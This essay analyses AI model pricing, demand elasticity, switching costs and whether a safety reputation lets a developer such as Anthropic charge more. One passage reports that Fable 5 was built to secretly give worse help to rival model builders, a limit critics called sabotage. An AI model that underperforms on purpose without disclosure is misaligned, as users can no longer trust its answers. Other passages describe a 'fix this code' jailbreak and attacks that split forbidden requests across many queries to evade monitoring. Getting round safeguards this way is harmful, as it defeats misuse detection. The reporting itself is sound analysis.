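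Demirer and colleagues followed several later releases in the same way. One was Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI offered for free in Roo Code, a popular coding tool. It became one of the most used models on OpenRouter within a week, but use of Claude Sonnet 4 continued on its earlier trend.

This method can easily miss a gradual loss of customers. It compares usage in the weeks before and after a release, and OpenRouter was growing so fast that a model could lose some customers to a rival and replace them with new ones. Other events in the same weeks, such as a large app joining the platform, could also have affected usage. On Azure, the share of customers using the most popular older models fell as soon as GPT-4o arrived in 2024. But nearly all the widely used models there were OpenAI's, so this too may mostly have been customers upgrading.

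### How much more customers buy when prices fall

A developer that has to match a rival's price cut can recover some of the lost revenue if customers buy more. The amount it recovers depends on the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in the amount bought when the price changes by 1%.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from open-weight models, since several companies often host the same model at different prices. They tracked each host's daily usage as its price changed relative to the others. Because the hosts run the same model, differences in model quality can't distort the comparison. In their preferred estimate, a 1% lower price was associated with 1.11% more tokens.

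*State of AI*, a study by Malika Aubakirova and colleagues that OpenRouter published in December 2025, covers more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's own data. It compared models and found that those priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06.

The estimates are far apart mainly because expensive models tend to be better, so comparing across models can make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues' own results show this bias. Their estimate is 0.55 when they compare across models and about 1.1 when they compare hosts of the same model.

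With a constant elasticity of 1.1, a 40% price cut multiplies the amount sold by 0.6⁻¹·¹, or about 1.75. The table shows this case and three others, the last of which is purely illustrative.

| Elasticity | Change in amount sold | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | +3% | −38% |
| 0.55 | +32% | −21% |
| 1.1 | +75% | +5% |
| 2.0 | +178% | +67% |

Profit can fall even when revenue rises 5%, because the developer has to serve 75% more tokens. If it originally spent 30 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving customers, it had 70 cents left for everything else. After the price cut, it would have about 53 cents left for each dollar of its original revenue, unless each token also became cheaper to serve.

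The 1.1 elasticity probably overstates what a whole developer gains in the first few weeks after a price cut. A customer can move between hosts of the same open-weight model without changing anything else, and OpenRouter's software often chooses the host automatically, partly on price. Moving from GPT to Claude takes more thought. If OpenAI matches Anthropic's cut, customers have no reason to move, so Anthropic gains only the extra work that lower prices make worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending across the market in the short run. The 2025 version of their paper called the elasticity preliminary, and the 2026 abstract doesn't mention it.

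Over a longer period, the response could be much larger. A company that sees the price of an agent halve might need six months to redesign its customer service around it, and a study of daily price changes would miss that. The hosts' behaviour also suggests a larger response. If the elasticity they face were only 1.1, a host with a thin margin could raise its price by 10%, lose about 10% of its tokens, take in almost the same revenue and save a tenth of its serving costs. Hosts that keep their prices low presumably expect that raising them would lose many more customers than that.

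How much demand grows when prices fall also depends on the kind of work. Lorica points out that companies build more software when software gets cheaper, but an insurer doesn't receive more claims because AI can process them faster. Most evidence on demand comes from programming, so it may overstate how much AI developers would gain from price cuts in the rest of the economy.

### What happens when cheap models arrive

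The economists Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin have modelled how a leading developer should set prices when some customers value accuracy more than others. In their model, each customer divides a budget of tokens among many tasks. More tokens make the answers more accurate, but each extra token helps less than the last. The seller can't see how much each customer values accuracy, so it offers a menu of plans and lets customers choose. When a cheap competitor enters, it takes the customers who value accuracy least, and the incumbent cuts its mid-range prices to keep others from following them.

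The success rates from the earlier example show why the middle is under the most pressure. The leader succeeds on 80% of jobs and spends $3 on each, while the entrant succeeds on 60% and charges $2. Suppose the leader charged $20 for a standard job and $100 for a high-stakes one before the entrant arrived.

The better model is worth an extra 80 cents to a customer whose value and failure cost add up to $4. The leader could charge this customer at most $2.80, which doesn't cover its costs, so the customer goes to the entrant. For a standard customer, with $60 at stake, the leader has to cut its price from $20 to $14. A customer with $1,000 at stake would pay up to $202, so the leader can keep its $100 price.

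This works only if the high-stakes customer can't buy the $14 plan instead. Developers try to prevent this by putting their best models and highest usage limits in the expensive plans. But when a mid-range model is nearly as good as the top one, even demanding customers have a reason to switch to it. Anthropic took that risk when it advertised Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price.

Actual prices in 2026 only partly fit the theory. Between June and December, the input price of the top models fell by about 20% and that of OpenAI's middle model by 60%, so developers did protect the prices of their most expensive products. But OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model the most, by 90%. It evidently didn't want to leave the cheapest work to DeepSeek, perhaps because a start-up that begins with cheap tasks may later bring its expensive ones to the same supplier.

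### How long a lead lasts

Capability leads used to last longer. According to Demirer and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led the intelligence index for roughly a year. Since April 2024, the lead has changed hands more often, and each new leader has usually been only slightly better than the last. Usage changes as quickly. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of tokens. Those same models had only about 30% three months earlier, and none of them had been released by February.

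Anthropic's customers switch to new models just as fast. Lorica, citing the prospectus, reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Customers therefore spent at least $13.6 billion on models they could not have bought in early spring.

Fradkin found in 2025 that Anthropic's customers leave an old Claude model within months, but mostly for a newer Claude. This could mean that they are very loyal or not loyal at all. Either way, Lorica warns, cutting research spending might improve margins for a while but would give competitors an opening.

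A shorter lead leaves less money to pay for the next model. Suppose the leader does a million jobs a month and starts 20 points ahead, with each point still worth 60 cents a job, and the rival catches up by three points a month. The premium starts at $12 a job, falls by $1.80 each month, and runs out in the seventh month. By then the leader has earned about $46 million more than it would have at the rival's price. If the rival catches up by six points a month, the premium runs out in the fourth month and the leader earns only about $26 million extra to put toward the same training bill.

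PitchBook estimated in the second quarter of 2026 that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. Since then, cheaper models have come close to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 within weeks of their release, which suggests a shorter half-life.

### OpenAI's gains and Anthropic's slower growth

In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Some customers were already complaining about cost. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

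By autumn OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic on at least one measure. OpenRouter looked at about 120,000 businesses that use tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two companies fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September, according to 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Most of the spending came from AI start-ups, which probably switch suppliers more readily than banks or hospitals.

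A developer can lose market share while its revenue grows. Anthropic's sales to these businesses would have fallen by a third if their combined spending had stayed the same, but would have held steady if that spending had grown by half. Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so overall it had a smaller share of a much larger market.

Its growth did slow, though. Nolan reports that revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. These percentages exaggerate the slowdown because the company was much bigger by the third quarter. It added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, about a fifth less.

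Lower prices explain only a little of the fall in Anthropic's growth. Growth fell by 97 percentage points, and the $600 million that the company lost to price reductions and discounts accounted for about five of them.

Mowshowitz mainly blames the models, saying that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 compared with the alternatives, that Fable had problems over the customer data Anthropic keeps, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that companies use less AI in the summer. Astra can't account for much of the quarter, because OpenAI released it on 3 September. GPT-5.6 is a more likely cause, since it was on sale from 9 July and was cheaper than Fable 5.

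凤凰网 adds that customers had begun to notice most tasks don't need the most advanced model. Many were using several models and sending some work to cheap Chinese ones. Some Claude users were also unhappy with the safety restrictions that Anthropic placed on Fable 5 at its launch in June.

A shortage of computing power may have held Anthropic back too. Its coding tool, Claude Code, was so popular in the spring that the service had frequent outages, and in the third quarter the company was still renting chips at high prices to meet demand. A developer short of chips can't sell as much as customers want to buy, and some customers will try a rival while they wait.

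The run rate rose by about $10 billion in October, the first full month of Opus 5.5. This fits Mowshowitz's explanation, because sales picked up after a better and cheaper model came out. It is also consistent with the end of a summer lull. If the models were the main reason for the change in sales, Anthropic's pricing power depends on the quality of each release, and a disappointing one can hurt sales within a few months.

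### What keeps customers from leaving

Customers may stay with a developer out of habit, or because switching is a nuisance, even when its model isn't the best. PitchBook argued before the autumn that this was Anthropic's real advantage. It put Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year and its share of corporate AI coding at 54%. Companies had built Claude Code into their legal compliance procedures and the systems that automatically test and release their software. PitchBook expected this to keep customers long after a lead on benchmarks had gone.

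A company that replaces such a tool has to rewrite its instructions to the model, test the results and persuade its security staff to approve the new supplier. Suppose this takes $200,000 of staff time. A company that spends $100,000 a year on Claude wouldn't switch to save 30%, because the savings would take almost seven years to cover the cost. One that spends $10 million a year would cover it in less than a month. Switching costs therefore protect a developer's income from small and medium customers much better than its income from the largest ones, who supply most of the money.

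OpenAI has tried to win these large customers. *최대 40% 할인 제안···오픈AI 파격 공세에 앤트로픽 고객 뺏기나* (김, 2026) reports that OpenAI was offering businesses discounts of up to 30% or 40% (the article gives both figures) and free use of its coding tool. The software companies Rippling and Replit were moving to OpenAI to save money. David Zhu, who runs the sales software start-up Reevo, was also moving work from Anthropic to OpenAI, partly to save money and partly to avoid depending on one supplier. But he told the *Wall Street Journal* that this preference might change again.

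Anthropic has been less generous with discounts than OpenAI. Large customers get lower rates by committing to spend a certain amount in a year. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI once a customer has used up what it bought. *Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026) cites managers at three software companies that buy from both, who say Anthropic ends the discount when a customer reaches the limit in its contract. The customer then has to negotiate a new deal or pay the higher price.

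Only a company with some pricing power can treat its largest customers like this. Discouraging extra use may also have suited Anthropic while it was short of chips. But the policy raises the price for the customers whose use is growing fastest, just when OpenAI is offering them a discount.

Buying through a cloud company also makes it easier for customers to stay with a developer. Sales through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica. A company that already buys its computing from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill and skip the months it might take to approve a new supplier. This convenience helped Anthropic grow, but it gives customers little reason to prefer Claude over another model in the same marketplace.

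Surveys suggest that Anthropic's customers have built less around its products than OpenAI's have. In an August survey on the platforms that companies use to build and run agents, 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's platform made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). These samples are small, but chance can't easily explain a gap of 31 percentage points. Companies that use Claude through another company's platform can replace it more easily.

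Records of customer behavior are mixed. On Azure, about half of companies used more than one model by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of those still did more than 90% of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues think these companies were trying out alternatives more than dividing their work between models. In OpenRouter's study of its own platform, about 40% of users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, an unusually high share for the platform. Users who arrive when a model is the first to solve their problem seem to stay longest.

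The best figure for Anthropic is the net revenue retention of 900% in the prospectus, which means that a group of existing customers spent nine times as much as a year earlier, after allowing for those who left. Lorica attributes this to customers who started small and expanded. The figure shows that few large customers had left by the middle of 2026, but it would still be very high even if many of them were sending half of their new work to OpenAI.

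Much of that growth came from a limited number of buyers and kinds of work. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, while non-coding users of Claude's corporate plan bring in less than $75 a month on average. Anthropic has not yet shown that many customers will pay a lot for the best model outside programming.

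Google's gains suggest that some customers are still very easy to win. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) reports that after Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, its share of OpenRouter customers' combined spending on Google and Anthropic models rose by more than ten percentage points in a week, to 51.5%. OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than almost anyone else, so Anthropic's other customers probably moved much less. But these OpenRouter customers had seemed strongly attached to Claude in 2025.

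## Whether a reputation for safety lets a developer charge more

A reputation for safety takes years to build, and a rival can't copy it by training a bigger model, whereas a lead in capability can disappear within weeks. If customers paid extra for a safer developer, premise 3 would depend less on staying ahead, and safety work would help pay for itself. In 2026 Anthropic's safety positions seem to have attracted some customers and driven away others, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI's risk to the world.

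### What a buyer gets from a safer model

A company that buys a safer model may get a more reliable tool that keeps its data secure, and may lower its own risk of a scandal or a lawsuit. These are private benefits, because they go to the company that pays for them. A safer model may also reduce the danger that AI poses to everyone else. That reduction is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they have paid.

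A developer can charge more for safety that benefits the buyer. Suppose a hospital group thinks an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of exposing its patients' records, which would cost the group $50 million. A model that halves this chance would save the group an average of $250,000 a year (0.5% × $50 million), so the group should be willing to pay up to that much extra.

The calculation is very different for a public good. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on safety research that prevents $20 billion a year in expected damage worldwide. A customer that buys a thousandth of the developer's output pays $1 million a year toward the research through higher prices. If it leaves for a cheaper rival and the research shrinks by a thousandth, expected damage worldwide rises by $20 million a year. The customer might bear a hundred-thousandth of that, or $200. By staying, it would pay $1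 million a year to avoid $200 in expected damage to itself, even though the research as a whole prevents twenty times as much damage as it costs.

Some buyers will pay more for a safer model because they care about its effects on other people, just as some people pay more for fair-trade coffee. But a purchasing manager will find the extra cost hard to justify to a finance director. Liability law could give customers a selfish reason to buy the safer model if courts made them pay for the harm their AI agents did to others.

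Safety measures that protect the public can make a product worse for the customer. A filter that stops a terrorist from learning about a virus will sometimes block a vaccine researcher too. The researcher's employer might therefore pay less for the model, even if it agrees that the filter should exist.

### Why buyers can't easily tell which model is safer

A programmer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code. Disastrous mistakes are much harder to test for because they are rare. If one model makes a disastrous mistake in one task out of 100,000 and a rival does so in one out of 10,000, a customer who tries each on 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing none from the safer model and a 90% chance of seeing none from the other. The customer will probably conclude that the models are equally safe, although one makes disastrous mistakes ten times as often.

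Buyers therefore have to rely on what developers say about themselves or on outside graders. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, gives an example of graders having little effect on the market. SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than $900 billion while those scores were public. The essay concludes that markets reward visible safety, such as a public refusal, but not safety that lies in decisions about training.

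The conclusion is plausible, but the valuation is weak evidence for it. Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that nobody could have noticed if the company had lost a few customers because of the lower score.

### What people will pay for safety

No published study appears to isolate what buyers will pay for a safer AI model. The closest research is about other products or about privacy.

*Study: Consumers Will Pay for Safer Food* (Andrews, 2011) reports that American shoppers are willing to pay more for food that is verifiably safer, but that the amount doesn't rise in proportion to how serious the illness could be. If buyers of AI think the same way, they will pay something to avoid small accidents, but the extra they pay to avoid catastrophes will be far too small for the difference in harm. Developers may also find it harder than food sellers to charge for safety, because safer food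 protects the shopper who buys it, while avoiding an AI catastrophe mostly protects people other than the buyer.

In *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised survey experiment in the United States and Europe, measuring how willing people were to adopt an imaginary app that reads their email to improve their writing. The experiment can show how much privacy matters to users, but because privacy benefits the users themselves, it doesn't show whether anyone would pay to make AI less dangerous to strangers.

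Researchers can use surveys to estimate what buyers would pay for safety. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024), in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk of traffic accidents, and varied the safety measure and whether it was a private or a public good. A similar survey could ask companies what they would pay for a model that is less likely to leak their data, which mainly benefits the buyer, and for one that is less likely to help somebody build a weapon, which mainly benefits the public.

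Without such a survey, prices offer a rough test. Most people in the industry would probably say that Anthropic has a stronger reputation for safety than OpenAI. Yet by December 2026 their price lists had largely converged, which suggests that customers weren't paying for Anthropic's reputation through list prices. The test is rough because the models aren't equally good, and because Anthropic could be using its reputation to sell more at the same price. Anthropic has also offered large customers smaller discounts than OpenAI has, which could reflect a safety premium, better coding models or a shortage of chips.

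The price comparisons in the demand studies are little help in judging whether a reputation for safety raises prices, either. Demirer and colleagues found a large price gap between closed and open models with equal test scores. Some of that gap may come from trust in the seller, but the study can't separate trust from support, convenience or quality that the tests missed.

The ideal comparison would be between two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells almost exactly that in Fable and Mythos, which share an underlying model, with fewer restrictions on Mythos. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* counts roughly 200 vetted organisations with access to Mythos and suggests that the restricted access has itself become part of what Anthropic sells. But these organisations went through vetting to get a model with fewer safeguards, because they want the capability that the safeguards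 hold back.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most public test began in February 2026, when it refused to let the American military use Claude for every lawful purpose because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

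Anthropic directly lost a $200 million contract, equal to about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that all government contracts make up less than 1% of annual revenue. The greater danger was that other customers would leave, especially companies that also sell to the military. Anthropic told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk, but it had a reason to emphasise the danger, since courts are more willing to step in early when the harm is serious.

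OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and some ChatGPT users publicly cancelled their subscriptions. Within days, Claude's phone app reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. This is evidence that a stand on principle can attract people, but the app is free to download, and subscriptions bring in only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

Businesses didn't leave in large numbers either. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in business customers, which Axios reported, dates from April, two months into the dispute, and its valuation more than doubled between February and May. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* credits much of this to the trust Anthropic earned when companies saw it accept a loss to keep its word. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with the popularity of Claude Code that spring. Separating the two effects would require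 a comparison with a similar company that had equally good models but accepted the Pentagon's terms, and no such company exists.

Refusing the Pentagon didn't visibly hurt Anthropic's other sales. Its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. There is also no sign that the refusal let it charge more, since its prices fell that summer along with everyone else's.

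The courts have split on the designation. In late March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked it and the accompanying orders, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In its final ruling on 27 August, the court held that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But in September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, Nolan reports, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

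The government is also an example of how slowly large customers switch developers. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Its leaders had publicly vowed to drop the company more than three months earlier. If a customer that wants to leave needs months to do so, others may be staying with Claude for reasons unrelated to trust.

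### The export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had announced the underlying class of model in April but held it back, partly because it was so good at getting past computer defences. Dianne Na Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company now felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

Three days later, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic told customers that it had to switch both models off for everyone to comply, according to a notice quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

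The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon, an Anthropic investor, appears to have reported it. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the method amounted to asking the model to "fix this code", an ordinary request from a programmer. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first programme of rewards for finding security flaws, reviewed the technical account and thought the model was working as intended. The White House called the problem very serious but kept its evidence classified, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

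Fable and Mythos returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

The interruption lasted nearly three weeks. Anthropic hasn't published how much revenue it lost, but the loss was probably a small part of what Fable would have earned, because customers could use Opus in the meantime. The damage to Fable's reputation for reliability may have been worse. Companies that had moved work to the new model lost access to it within hours, and foreign customers learned that a decision in Washington could cut them off.

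It is hard to say how much Anthropic's safety position contributed to the government's restrictions. The immediate cause was a weakness in its safeguards, which any developer could have. But Anthropic had said publicly that this class of model was dangerous, which made it easier for officials to treat it that way and harder for the company to object. Stratechery asks why Anthropic released Fable if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it then fought the restrictions. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. That answer is reasonable, but a developer that had never warned about its models might not have needed to give it.

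### Fable's data-retention rule

Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic discarded their prompts and Claude's answers after analysing them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and answers for Fable and Mythos be stored for 30 days, even for these customers.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives a safety reason for retaining data. Some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each may look harmless by itself. Spies and extortionists may likewise split an operation into many separate tasks. A system that deletes every request after answering it can't detect these patterns.

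Stratechery suspected that Anthropic had another motive for storing the data, since records of real work are extremely valuable for training better models. Anthropic had promised not to train on the data but hadn't given it to a third party to guarantee this. Stratechery expected the company to start training on it eventually if customers didn't leave.

The evidence favours Anthropic's explanation. When customers bought Fable through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored data stayed in the customer's own cloud environment. The replacement that Anthropic announced in September also keeps the data from Anthropic, which would be an unlikely choice if it had wanted the data for training. Anthropic made that change only after customers complained, so the suspicion was never fully tested. But the rule was at least designed as a safety measure, and customers disliked it.

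Anthropic's data retention requirement was most unpopular with banks, hospitals and law firms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that firms in regulated industries couldn't adopt the models it covered, because letting another company store their confidential data conflicted with privacy rules. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. OpenAI and other rivals kept offering zero retention, and in August OpenAI announced a system for monitoring misuse without keeping customers' prompts. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

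Anthropic changed course on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) described a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that stores the data in a cloud account the customer controls. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without Anthropic retaining their data. Anthropic therefore served some of its largest customers for a while without the records it had said it needed to catch sophisticated misuse. In late November, customers gained the option of keeping the data on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

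The new system also gives customers more of the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that alerts about suspicious activity go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This should work well when a criminal has stolen a customer's password, because the customer wants to know, but it looks much weaker if the customer is misusing the model.

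Nobody has published how much the retention rule cost in sales. Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus, and Mowshowitz lists it among several reasons for weak growth in the third quarter. Price cuts and discounts cost about $600 million that quarter. To match that, the sales lost to the rule would have had to equal about 5% of Anthropic's revenue in July and August, the two months of the quarter when the rule was fully in force. That seems high, because consumers and most businesses already had their data stored, and customers who refused Fable could still buy Opus with zero retention. But the customers the rule did affect included banks and hospitals, which are supposed to value a safety-focused supplier most.

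### Refusals and hidden limits

Fable's filters pass some questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions.

Safety filters can reduce the premium far more for some customers than they do on average. In the earlier example of a leader that succeeds on 80% of jobs and a rival that succeeds on 60%, each percentage point of lead was worth 60 cents, so the leader could charge $12 more per job. If the leader's filters send 5% of jobs to a model no better than the rival's, its overall success rate drops to 79% and the premium to $11.40. A typical customer would barely notice. But if the filters catch half the jobs at a biotech company, the success rate there falls to 70% and the premium to $6.

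Some critics claimed this had already happened. The Monexus (2026) reported their view that Fable's restrictions were pushing American biotech companies towards Chinese open-weight models. Biotech companies are the sort of customer one would expect to leave, but the claim appeared four days after Fable's launch, too early for many of them to have moved.

The filter Anthropic added in July may have made refusals more common for programmers. If the jailbreak looked like an ordinary request to fix code, any filter that blocks it in over 99% of cases will probably block some honest requests too.

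Other customers want a model that refuses some requests. A retailer that uses Claude to answer shoppers' questions doesn't want it to write abuse or give dangerous medical advice, because any news coverage would name the retailer. A cautious model is worth more to this buyer. The commercial effect of refusals therefore depends on the customer, and a developer can reduce the revenue lost to refusals by giving vetted customers fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

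Customers objected even more strongly to a limit they couldn't see. Anthropic disclosed in its 319-page safety document for Fable that the model would secretly give worse help to people building rival frontier models. Anthropic was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, and expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the limit "secret sabotage". About a day after researchers found the passage, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible, but kept it in place.

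Very few customers were building frontier models, so the anger was mainly about reliability rather than lost work. A customer who knows that a model may underperform on purpose, without notice, has to wonder whether each disappointing answer was deliberate. Anthropic had tried to reduce a risk to the world in a way that made its product less reliable for buyers.

Customers who broke Anthropic's rules supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some experts quoted in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) believe that much of this came from distillation, in which a company queries a model on a huge scale and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic told investors that tighter enforcement could reduce its revenue and growth, according to *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*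 (EconoTimes, 2026). The revenue from these customers is larger than Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion over the same period, so strict enforcement would be expensive. But stopping distillation would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, which gives it a commercial reason to accept some of that cost.

### What Anthropic told investors about its reputation

In its prospectus, Anthropic treats its safety reputation partly as a source of risk. The company warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra contract protections (as Nolan reports). It also warned that the government's attitude could affect Anthropic's relations with commercial customers and partners.

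Anthropic's political risks go beyond one contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic listed investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble getting visas for its staff. It also named a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls. It still expects to keep backing political groups and speaking publicly about AI policy.

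Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over any they leave out. SpaceX also warned in its prospectus that worse relations with the government could hurt its business. But several of Anthropic's warnings describe things that had already happened to it. Selective enforcement is also a serious problem for a company in a price war, because a rival that says less about safety doesn't face it.

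### Hiring, investors and regulated customers

Even if a reputation for safety doesn't let a developer charge more, it could still help financially by lowering costs or attracting better staff. Stratechery argues that Anthropic's real advantage is in attracting staff, because researchers want to build extremely powerful AI and also to feel that they are protecting the world from it, and Anthropic lets them do both. Stratechery also says that OpenAI spent years divided over whether it was a laboratory or a consumer company, and lost many talented people, particularly to Anthropic.

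The direct saving on wages is probably modest. If 1,000 researchers each accepted $500,000 a year less to work for a company they believed in, Anthropic would save $500 million a year. At third-quarter sales, it could raise the same amount by increasing prices about 0.7%. The greater benefit is that good researchers build better models, and customers do pay for those. Safety then supports premise 3 indirectly, through capability. This depends on employees continuing to believe in the mission, so Anthropic has a commercial reason not to visibly abandon its safety work.

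The evidence on investors is thinner. Fried quotes the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz on the case for and against a very high valuation for Anthropic, and safety is not among the reasons on either side. Tunguz's reasons in favour were fast growth, a high margin and an operating profit, and his reasons against were the company's computing commitments and the lack of any guarantee that customers will stay.

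Regulated customers are the most likely to pay a premium for safety, because a leak or a scandal costs them so much, and they could afford it. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year each. According to Fried, these payments were less than 0.1% of the companies' costs in the third quarter, so a 10% safety premium would add less than 0.01%.

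But in 2026 these customers demanded control over their own data, and they preferred suppliers that kept less of it. According to Anthropic, they generally accepted that storing data helps to catch misuse, but many still found it difficult to use a model if the supplier stored their data. Rivals can also copy a privacy feature that sells. OpenAI announced its version a month before Anthropic did, so neither company could charge much extra for it.

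## Whether competition makes developers spend less on safety

If customers pay little extra for a developer's reputation for safety, the developer could probably cut its safety work without losing many of them. Premise 4 is that it keeps paying for this work even while rivals are taking its customers. Outsiders can't test this premise directly because developers don't publish their safety budgets. The indirect evidence comes from economic theory, industries with longer accident records, and AI developers' public decisions.

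### Spending less and releasing sooner

A developer under pressure can pay for fewer safety researchers and less computing, or release a model before finishing its tests. A company could double its alignment team and still halve the time it spends testing each model, so a growing safety budget doesn't prove that a developer has become more careful.

Delaying a model's release for safety testing may well cost a developer more than employing safety researchers. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each month of delay would cost about $570 million in sales, less the cost of serving those customers. The 300 safety researchers in the earlier estimate cost $300 million a year. The company might therefore be willing to employ all 300 but still object to another month of testing.

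When a rival catches up faster, a month's delay costs the leader a larger share of what it earns from its lead. In the earlier example, the leader starts 20 points ahead. If a rival gains three points a month, the leader earns about $46 million extra before the lead runs out, and a month's delay costs $12 million of that, or about a quarter. If the rival gains six points a month, the leader earns only $26 million extra, and the same delay costs nearly half of it.

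### Why profits could push either way

The simplest worry about premise 4 is that a developer with thin profits has less to spend and will cut the work its customers would take longest to miss. Long-term safety research is an obvious candidate.

Lower expected profits can also give a company less reason to be cautious, even if it has plenty of cash. Suppose a safety measure costs $500 million and reduces the chance of a ruinous accident by one percentage point. If the company expects future profits worth $100 billion, the measure saves it $1 billion on average, so it is worth the cost. If price competition reduces those future profits to $20 billion, the measure saves only $200 million on average, and a company that cared only about profit would drop it.

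But large profits also give developers a reason to race. If the first company to build the next generation of models will earn $100 billion and the runner-up $20 billion, coming first is worth an extra $80 billion. If a price war cuts the winner's earnings to $25 billion and the runner-up still earns $20 billion, coming first is worth only $5 billion more. Price competition could therefore make developers both less careful about accidents and less eager to race, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

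Even a very profitable company has too little reason to be careful, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Nolan reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, the owners of a $1 trillion company would bear at most a tenth of it.

### A model of a race

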